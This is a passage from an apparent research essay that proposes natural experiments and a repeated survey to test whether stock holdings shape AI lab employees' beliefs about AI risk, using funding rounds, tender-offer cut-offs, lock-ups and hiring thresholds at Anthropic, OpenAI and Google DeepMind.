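|---|---|---|
| American economics students in the 1993 study | Probably, since much of the gap existed in the first two years | Perhaps |
| Zurich economics and business students | Yes | No clear effect |
| University of Washington students | Yes, among economics majors | Yes, but only among students with other majors |
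| Google employees | Perhaps, since new hires were more optimistic | Probably, since the bias varied with the share price |
| Stock analysts | Yes, in which companies they covered | Not separately measured |
| Managers of housing securities | Not measured | Not measured |
| Employees paid in options | Probably, judging by companies' pay decisions | Not measured |

Selection has clear support in three of the seven cases. The University of Washington is the only case with clear evidence of both selection and a change caused by training, and the two effects appeared in different groups of students. This count probably overstates the case for selection, because the research on analysts and options was designed mainly to detect it. Only the studies of students measured the same people repeatedly alongside a comparison group, and those students had no large financial stake in whether economics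 was right.

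## Natural experiments that could separate the explanations at AI labs

Unlike those students, lab employees have a large financial stake in the answer. If two engineers join Anthropic a few weeks apart and investors reprice the company in between, one can end up with twice as much stock as the other. The timing creates a natural experiment because it changes how much stock people own for reasons unrelated to their beliefs.

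The designs below are proposals for AI labs, not completed research. The last column shows where researchers have used a similar method on another group.

| Proposed design | What varies | Groups to compare | Who has used a similar method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding rounds | Share price when the employee joined | Staff who joined just before and just after a jump in valuation | Frank and colleagues, on economics students |
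| Tender-offer cut-offs | Permission to sell | Staff just over and just under the required tenure | Proposal only |
| Price swings and lock-ups | Value of the stock, then freedom to sell it | Anthropic staff with large and small original grants | Cowgill and colleagues, on Google's share price |
| Google DeepMind | How much the stock depends on AI | DeepMind staff and staff at Anthropic or OpenAI | Cheng and colleagues, on bankers and other professionals |
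| Near misses | Getting the job | Candidates just above and just below the hiring line | Proposal only |
| Leavers | Stock kept after leaving | Former staff who kept, sold or gave up equity | McNichols and O'Brien, on analysts who dropped companies |
| Earlier writings | Time before and after joining | The same people, and similar writers who never joined | Frey and Meier, on Zurich students |

### Staff who joined either side of a funding round

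An Anthropic employee's wealth depends heavily on when they joined. Smith quotes Andrew Benson's estimates of what staff would own at a $2 trillion valuation. The last column below multiplies them by 0.75 to match the $1.5 trillion fully diluted valuation at the offer price of $83 a share.

| Year of hire | People | Each at $2 trillion | Each at $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 300–500 | $110m–$400m | $83m–$300m |
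| 2024 | 440–640 | $200m–$300m | $150m–$225m |
| 2025 | about 1,360 | $70m–$95m | $53m–$71m |
| 2026 | about 3,000 | $10m–$20m | $8m–$15m |

These rough estimates count only options and stock units, so they may miss shares that the earliest employees own outright. That could explain why the range for 2023 starts below the one for 2024.

The middle of the range is about $62 million for 2025 hires and $11 million for 2026 hires. But those averages exaggerate the difference between people who joined a few months apart, because the share price rose throughout both years. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion just over a year later, according to Fortune (2026). Dataconomy reports that the valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion on 12 February 2026. The February figure includes new investment. Without it, the valuation was about $350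 billion, so the share price had risen to at most 1.9 times its September level.

Suppose Anthropic offers recruits a fixed dollar amount of stock and converts it into shares at the latest funding price. A recruit who joined in December 2025 would receive 1.9 times as many shares as one who joined in March 2026 on the same terms. If the March recruit's stake was worth $15 million at the offer price, the December recruit's was worth about $29 million.

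A study could compare staff who joined between October and December 2025 with those who joined between mid-February and mid-May 2026. Write A for the average answer of the late-2025 group and B for that of the early-2026 group. The difference-in-differences is

D = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

"Before" means before each person joined, and "after" means a survey of everyone on the same later date. The question should be one on which equity clearly favors an answer, such as the chance that Anthropic makes an AI catastrophe less likely. In this invented example, the early-2026 group starts out slightly less confident:

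| Group | Before joining | Later survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-2025 hires, larger stakes | 60% | 68% | +8 points |
| Early-2026 hires, smaller stakes | 57% | 62% | +5 points |
| Difference | 3 points | 6 points | D = +3 points |

Only half of the final 6-point gap could be due to the larger stakes, because the other half existed before either group joined. D would be about zero if selection were the whole explanation, and positive if equity makes people think better of their employer and larger stakes have a larger effect. Inside information and socialisation should affect both groups similarly, although the late-2025 group has had a few more months of each.

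The calculation assumes that both groups' answers would have changed by the same amount if their stakes had been equal. People who joined in January and early February 2026 help to check this, because they arrived later than the late-2025 hires but at the same share price. If stock is the cause, the two groups' answers should change by a similar amount. If the months spent at the company matter instead, the change should shrink gradually with each later joining date, with no sudden drop on 12 February.

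The test could fail if candidates who heard that a funding round was coming rushed to accept, which would put more people who care about money in the first group. It could also fail if Anthropic offered larger dollar grants as its share price rose, or set the number of shares on a date other than the first day of work. The mix of jobs changed as the company grew, so the study should compare engineers with engineers and salespeople with salespeople. It should also include people who have since left.

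The "before" answers are hard to get for people who have already joined. Some will have published dated forecasts, but most won't have. Researchers could instead survey both groups now, then repeat the survey after the next sharp move in the share price. A 10% rise would add $2.9 million to the December recruit's stake and $1.5 million to the March recruit's, so if equity influences beliefs, the December group's answers should change more.

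### How many people the comparison needs

Small effects are easy to miss in small groups. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d (80% power). For d = 0.2, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or about 390 people per group. If answers vary as much as they did in the LEAP panel's forecasts of rapid progress, 0.2 standard deviations is 3 percentage points, the size of D in the example.

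Measuring the same people twice multiplies the required sample size by 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between a person's two answers. At r = 0.5, the sample size stays at about 390. It falls to about 160 if answers are more stable, with r = 0.8, and rises to about 630 at r = 0.2. Using a poor record of what people believed before joining could therefore require a larger sample than using no record.

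Anthropic barely has enough people for this. Going by Benson's figures, about 340 current employees joined in a typical three months of 2025. The company then grew from about 2,300 employees at the end of that year to around 3,000 in mid-May, which suggests that roughly 470 joined in the three months after the February round. If everyone answers, groups of 340 and 470 have about the same power as two groups of 390. If only half answer, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect rises to 0.28 standard deviations, or about 4 points.

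Researchers could include people who joined earlier or later, but the groups would then be less alike, and the late May valuation of $965 billion limits how far the second group's joining dates can extend. Detecting an effect as small as the debating experiments suggest, about 2 points between people with and without a stake, would require about 880 people per group. The difference here could be even smaller, because both groups own millions of dollars in stock. If having any stake is what matters, D could be zero even though equity had influenced everybody. A clearly positive D would therefore be informative, but a D near zero would only rule out a large effect of doubling the stake.

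### Why valuations and capabilities rise together

Investors usually pay more for a lab because its technology or sales have improved. In August 2025, OpenAI's staff were preparing to sell shares at a valuation of $500 billion while a funding round at $300 billion was still open. The share-sale talks came soon after the release of GPT-5 (Clark, 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*). An employee who became more confident about AI that month might have been reacting to the higher share price or to the new model.

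Comparing OpenAI's staff with outsiders would not separate the effect of owning stock from the effect of what staff learned from GPT-5. It would be better to compare two OpenAI employees who had the same access to GPT-5 but owned very different amounts of stock. Researchers could then subtract one employee's change in beliefs about AI risk from the other's, which would remove the effect of whatever the release taught them both.

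The effect of a model release on beliefs cancels out of a comparison between employees with more and less stock only if both groups knew the same things beforehand and learned the same amount from the release. Early employees own more stock and may work closer to unreleased models, so researchers should compare people on the same team who joined at nearly the same time. Researchers could also ask all employees which models they had used before the release, since an employee in sales may first see a new system on the day customers do.

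Some AI companies' shares fall while the technology keeps improving. Shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. AI advanced quickly over those months. If Cerebras employees came to expect faster progress as their stock lost value, information would explain their beliefs better than equity. But Cerebras does not train frontier models, and its staff may see little of the labs' internal results.

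### Tender-offer cut-offs

Private labs limit who may sell in a tender offer, usually by tenure. The Anthropic rules below come from The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* and Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. The OpenAI rules come from Goldman's *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* (2024) and from two reports on the 2025 sale, one by Clark and the other The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*.

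| Sale | Who could sell | Limit per person | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | Holders of stock units issued more than two years earlier | $10m | $157bn |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Staff with at least two years at the company | 20% of shares, up to $2m | $61.5bn |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Staff with two years at the company, or two years of holding shares | $30m | $500bn |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Staff with at least one year at the company | Not reported | about $350bn |

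The two versions of OpenAI's 2025 rule differ. Clark described a requirement of two years at the company, while The Decoder and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025) describe a requirement to have held the shares for two years. An employee with 25 months at OpenAI and a grant from the previous year could meet the first requirement but not the second for that grant, so a study would need the wording OpenAI sent to its staff.

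Under a two-year tenure rule, an employee a week past the cut-off could sell shares, while a similar colleague a week short of it could not. Comparing people on either side of such a cut-off is called a regression discontinuity, and it assumes that nothing else changes abruptly there. If equity makes people think well of their employer, employees who could reduce their holdings should afterwards view the company somewhat less favorably than those just short of the cut-off. If selection, inside information or socialization explains their views instead, there should be no such gap, because two weeks of tenure hardly change any of these.

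The comparison must cover everyone who was allowed to sell, not just those who did, because selling is a choice. OpenAI planned to make $10.3 billion of stock available in the 2025 sale, and staff sold about $6.6 billion. According to SiliconANGLE, employees reportedly took this as a sign of confidence. Anthropic's staff also sold less than investors had expected in early 2026, according to SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026). Comparing sellers with those who kept their shares would therefore mostly confirm that confident people don't sell, though some may have held on for tax reasons or to wait for a listing.

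If half of the eligible employees sold, and eligible staff were on average 1 point less favorable than their ineligible colleagues, selling would have lowered the sellers' answers by about 2 points. This estimate assumes that permission to sell did not change the views of people who kept all their stock. It might have, since people who turn down a large payout have good reason to convince themselves that the stock is worth keeping.

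The timing of the cutoff could spoil the test, because people who joined OpenAI just before October 2023 qualified for the 2025 sale, while many of those who missed it joined around the time the board dismissed Altman that November. The groups are also small. OpenAI's headcount grew by about 44 a month during 2023, so three months of hiring provides about 130 people on each side, too few to reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.35 standard deviations. Anyone planning to leave also has a reason to wait until they qualify, so the study should group people by joining date, whether or not they stayed.

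OpenAI's limits on employee share sales may offer another test. In the 2025 sale, it raised the maximum per person from $10 million to $30 million at investors' request. About 75 of the more than 600 sellers reached the new maximum, selling roughly $2.25 billion in total, about a third of the sale. The higher limit mattered only to people with more than $10 million to sell, and no one's beliefs about AI prompted the increase. Researchers could compare how views changed among staff just above and well below $10 million, but there are probably too few of them to detect anything but a very large effect.

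OpenAI itself has since bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. This purchase is the most recent chance to apply the test at OpenAI, if the company would disclose who was eligible.

### What a sale changes

Suppose an employee with $20 million in stock sells half of it. Ignoring tax, she now has $10 million in cash and $10 million that still depends on the company. She has less financial motive to believe the company will do well, and she also has enough money to leave, annoy her manager or tell a reporter what she thinks. If she becomes more critical of the company, either change could be the cause.

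Other events change one of the two without the other:

| Event | Cash and other secure wealth | Stock still at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Employee sells shares | Rises | Falls |
| Share price falls during a lock-up | No change | Falls |
| Share price rises during a lock-up | No change | Rises |
| Company pays a cash bonus | Rises | No change |

If employees grow more critical both after selling stock and after its price falls, their exposure to the stock is the more likely cause. If they grow more critical after a sale and after a cash bonus but not after a fall in price, financial security matters more. A fall in price is harder to interpret because it may also leave employees annoyed with the company or worried about its future.

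Financial security may change only what employees are willing to say. Researchers could ask the same employee for a confidential risk estimate before and after the sale and compare both estimates with her public statements. If she put the risk of a catastrophe at 25% both times but mentioned the danger openly only after selling, the sale changed what she said publicly without changing what she believed.

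### Anthropic's listing and share price

Anthropic's share price now gives all its employees a visible gain or loss every day. Between 19 and 24 November, the closing price fell from $97.17 to $81.91. Employees held roughly 2.9 billion options and other awards, so their average paper loss was about $8 million. According to EconoTimes, the shares rose 10.98% on 4 December. That added about $5 million per person.

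Researchers could give each employee a short survey on a randomly chosen day. Employees surveyed the day after a sharp rise in the share price would then differ only by chance from those surveyed the day before. The incentive effect, unlike selection, predicts that answers would follow the share price and would follow it more closely among employees with larger original grants, so the study would check for both patterns.

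The cause of each price move matters, because news about AI can change beliefs directly. The fall on 20 November is a fairly good case. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026) reports that it was part of a sell-off that also hit other American technology stocks and Asian markets. The fall on 24 November is harder to use. Its cause was "not immediately clear", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026), and an analyst quoted in Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) called it "the real price discovery". If investors were only working out what the company was worth, employees could learn little about AI from the move. But on the same day Axios published its report that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their unreleased models, which gave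 anyone who read it a reason to become more worried regardless of the share price.

Lock-up dates have an advantage over price moves because the company set them in advance. Staff and other non-founder insiders could sell 315 million shares on the first trading day, a number capped at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). That implies total locked-up holdings of about 3.15 billion shares. The further 35% that becomes available after the annual results would be about 1.1 billion shares, out of a total release that MarketWatch puts at 1.7 billion.

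That release will be difficult to study because it takes place on the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its results, so employees will learn how the business is doing and gain the right to sell at almost the same time. A survey could ask for their views before the results, on the day between the results and the release, and after the release. The smaller batches on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February do not coincide with annual results, but they include investors' shares, so researchers would need to know how many belong to staff.

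All employees reach these dates together, so the comparison has to be between people with a lot of vested stock and people with little. Coxon's account of his resignation suggests a possible dividing line, since Anthropic's staff own none of their grant until they have worked there for six months. Anyone who joined after about 19 May 2026 had no vested stock to sell on the day of the listing. But investors raised the company's valuation to $965 billion in late May, so people who joined before that date could sell and had also received cheaper stock. The comparison would show the combined effect of both advantages.

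The election in early November caused another sell-off in technology stocks, according to The Information. Anthropic had not yet listed, but the holdings of employees at public companies such as Alphabet changed in value. Because the cause was political, the sell-off gave them no new evidence about what AI can do. It could still have changed their expectations of regulation, so a study of its effect on their beliefs should leave out questions about whether governments will slow development.

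### Google DeepMind staff

Google DeepMind's researchers also train frontier models, but the value of their Alphabet stock depends partly on search advertising and other businesses. If equity shapes beliefs about AI, they should be less inclined than Anthropic's or OpenAI's staff to expect fast and profitable progress. They may still have a strong reason to think well of their employer, because a serious scandal at DeepMind would hurt Alphabet.

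The comparison assumes that staff at the three labs would otherwise hold similar views, which is doubtful. Anthropic recruited from the AI safety community, and the labs have different leaders and models. Google was also an early investor in Anthropic, as Fortune notes, so DeepMind employees gain a little when Anthropic does well. A difference in beliefs between companies would therefore be very weak evidence about the effect of equity.

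People who move between labs provide a better comparison than recruits from universities, because they already know what a frontier lab's unreleased systems can do and so should gain less inside information from the move. Researchers could survey DeepMind employees who have accepted a job at Anthropic before they leave and again a year later, along with similar colleagues who stay. Both groups would start with the same employer, but the movers' finances would then depend much more on one AI company. New colleagues might also change the movers' beliefs, so the study should check whether beliefs change more among movers with larger equity grants.

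Events that affect Alphabet for reasons unrelated to AI could also help. If a court ruling on search advertising raised its share price by 8% in one day, DeepMind staff would be richer without having learned anything about their models. Their views of AI should change little if incentives work through AI profits, but a good mood from becoming richer could make them more hopeful about everything. Cowgill and colleagues found that Google employees were more optimistic on days when the share price rose. Either effect could explain this, and this design might separate them.

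### Candidates who nearly joined

Everyone who applies to a lab has already gone through the attraction stage of selection, so comparing successful applicants with those who just missed an offer would remove much of the difference between lab staff and outsiders. If a lab scores candidates from 1 to 100 and generally hires those above 80, people who scored 79 and 81 should be nearly identical before the higher scorers start work.

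A gap between the two groups a year later would show the effect of the whole job, so it could come from equity, inside information or colleagues. Comparing answers to different questions would help somewhat to separate these, because inside information should mostly affect forecasts of what AI will be able to do, while equity should mostly affect views of the company. A gap that grew with the size of the original grant would be stronger evidence for equity.

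Anthropic's culture interview makes the comparison harder, because people who fail it probably differ from those who pass in ways that affect their beliefs about AI risk. The study should therefore use only candidates who passed the culture interview and scored near the hiring cutoff on technical skill. Interviewers would also have to record their scores before deciding whom to hire, or they could adjust a score to justify hiring someone they liked.

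Rejection can also change beliefs. A candidate who narrowly missed a job that would have made them rich may decide that the company was reckless anyway. Hired and rejected candidates would then differ in their beliefs even if the job had no effect on those who got it. Many candidates who narrowly miss out will also join another lab. Comparing them with hires would still help answer questions about Anthropic in particular, but it could not show what somebody with no lab job would think about AI in general.

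Comparing people who accepted an offer with people who declined one mainly measures selection at the final stage. Researchers should survey everyone who has an offer before they decide, because people tend to justify their choices afterwards. If those who later decline are already more worried about AI risk, selection has affected who joins. If the two groups have similar views at that point but differ a year later, something about the job or the decision has changed them.

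### Former staff who kept, sold or gave up equity

People who leave a lab lose access to its unreleased models and no longer spend their days with its staff, but many still own its stock. They are one of the few groups who keep their equity after the other influences have largely stopped.

If equity shapes beliefs, former employees who kept large holdings should continue to view the company favourably, while those who sold should move towards outsiders' views. Inside information and new colleagues should affect both groups in the same way.

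Comparing former employees who kept their shares with those who didn't is a weak test, because leavers usually decide for themselves whether to keep them. Coxon, for example, gave up his Anthropic grant by leaving before any of it vested, because he was worried about AI. We would learn almost nothing about the effect of stock by comparing him with a satisfied former colleague who stayed for three years and kept all their shares.

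Company rules sometimes limit how much stock people can sell. In OpenAI's December 2024 sale, about 400 current and former employees owned $2 billion of eligible stock, but the buyer, SoftBank, wanted at most $1.6 billion. Goldman reports that current employees could each sell the full $10 million. If too many people wanted to sell, OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million, so some of them may have had to keep stock they had tried to sell. Researchers could compare the beliefs about AI risk of people who wanted to sell the same amount but could sell different fractions of it. They would need about 200 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, and OpenAI must have cut back the orders of far fewer former employees than that.

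Staff who move to a competitor may own stock in both companies. Goldman suggests that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic would have qualified to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned, though Anthropic declined to comment. A study could compare former OpenAI employees at Anthropic who own OpenAI shares with those who don't. If owning a company's stock makes people judge it more favorably, the shareholders should rate OpenAI's safety work more highly. Length of service is a likely confounder, because people who stayed at OpenAI longer have more shares and perhaps liked it better to begin with.

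### Views that people recorded before joining

Some lab employees wrote about AI risk long before they applied. Joe Carlsmith, for example, published his views before he joined Anthropic in 2025, and others wrote papers, blog posts, forum comments or dated forecasts.

Researchers could collect statements that lab employees made in the three years before and after joining, remove names and dates, and ask raters to judge how much worry about AI risk each one expresses. They would do the same for people who wrote similar things but never worked at a lab. If the employees' views already differed from the comparison group's before they applied, selection is part of the explanation. If the two groups' views matched at first and diverged only after the employees joined, the job probably changed the employees' views. Researchers could also identify the month in which the change began. A shift before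 the first interview cannot be an effect of the job, although someone who hopes to be hired may already have a reason to think better of the company.

People can change what they publish without changing their beliefs. An employee may avoid a subject because her company's lawyers have asked her to, or because any comment could end up in a newspaper. If worried staff stop writing while confident staff continue, employees will seem to have become more optimistic. The study should therefore count the employees who stop writing, and privately ask a sample of the writers whether their latest public statement still matches what they think.

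People with a public record also tend to care more about AI risk than an ordinary engineer does, and they have a reputation for consistency to protect, so owning stock may influence them less than it influences their colleagues. Forecasting websites and panels such as LEAP offer a less selective record, because their members answer questions that somebody else has chosen. Few members are likely to join a lab in any one year, but the organisers could build a larger sample by tracking those who do over several years.

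### The missing survey

Nearly all these designs need the same information, which is what employees owned, when they owned it and what they believed before they were hired. A repeated survey run by an outside organisation could collect it across several labs at once. It would need at least the following:

| Part of the survey | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Participants | Staff in every department, along with applicants, leavers and comparable people outside the labs |
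| Timing | Every three months, with short extra rounds around share sales and lock-up dates |
| Equity | Bands for the value of the original grant, vested stock, unvested stock and stock sold |
| Earlier beliefs | Answers that candidates gave when they applied, sealed until later, or dated writings |
| Information and colleagues | Access to unreleased models, team and date of joining |
| Main questions | Arrival of powerful AI, risk at a given speed of progress, the employer's effect on that risk, and whether the employer should stop alone |
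| Short-term forecasts | Events that will happen or fail to happen within three to twelve months |

Employees could report their equity in bands of under $1 million, $1–5 million, $5–20 million, $20–100 million and over $100 million, which would reveal less private detail than exact figures. The size of the original grant matters most, because employees choose how much to sell.

The short-term forecasts would show whether people with more stock make larger mistakes in the company's favor. Suppose staff with large grants assign an average probability of 70% to twenty pieces of good news about their employer, and eleven (55%) happen. They were too optimistic by 15 percentage points. If staff with small grants gave an average of 58%, they were too optimistic by only 3 points. The list should also include bad news, such as a safety incident or a delayed release, so that a person who gives high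 probabilities to everything does not look like an optimist. Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored this way, but an employee who consistently expects too much of her own company's safety work has shown a relevant bias.

An outside organisation can link a person's answers over time without telling the lab who gave them. It would send each employee a code, store the list of names separately and delete it when the study ended. It should also not publish results for groups of fewer than about twenty people, because colleagues could easily identify an alignment researcher who joined in 2022 and owns more than $100 million in stock.

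The survey could easily include a randomized experiment. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would estimate the value of their stock before answering the questions about AI, and the other half would do so afterwards. If thinking about the money changes people's answers, the two halves will differ, and selection cannot explain the difference. This test needs about 780 people, or 15% of Anthropic's staff, and they can come from any year of hire. It could still miss an effect of equity, because a reminder is a much weaker influence than years of ownership and may not affect people who already think about their stock often.

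### Why labs and employees might refuse

A lab has little to gain from finding out that its stock makes employees overconfident. Critics and regulators would quote the result, and competitors could use it in recruiting. A finding that employees are far more worried than their executives could be just as unwelcome. At public companies, staff forecasts about product launches or revenue may also contain inside information that investors could trade on. A cautious lawyer might say no even if the organisers kept those forecasts sealed until each event had occurred.

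Employees may also decline because few people want to tell a stranger that they own $30 million in stock, and staff who remember OpenAI's exit agreements may not trust a promise of anonymity. Payment would not help much, since very few AI company staff completed Karger and colleagues' survey even at $100 an hour. A survey of all 5,300 Anthropic employees would get about 185 answers at the LEAP panel's 3.5% response rate for industry, fewer than half the number needed for one group in the comparison of late-2025 and early-2026 hires.

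Employees who answered might also differ from those who didn't. Someone who has begun to doubt the company might welcome an anonymous survey, or might avoid it for fear of exposure. A lab could reduce this problem by giving the organisers totals for its whole workforce, such as the number of people in each equity band and year of hire, so that they could see which groups were underrepresented. It could also set aside paid time for the survey without learning who took part.

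Labs might be more willing to take part in a study together than alone. The organisers could promise to combine the results and publish nothing about any single company, while comparing how people rate their own employer with how they rate its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, so they can cooperate when neither expects to lose by it. If the labs refused, outside researchers could follow former employees and study what current staff wrote before they joined, but they would have to rely on volunteers to disclose how much stock they own.
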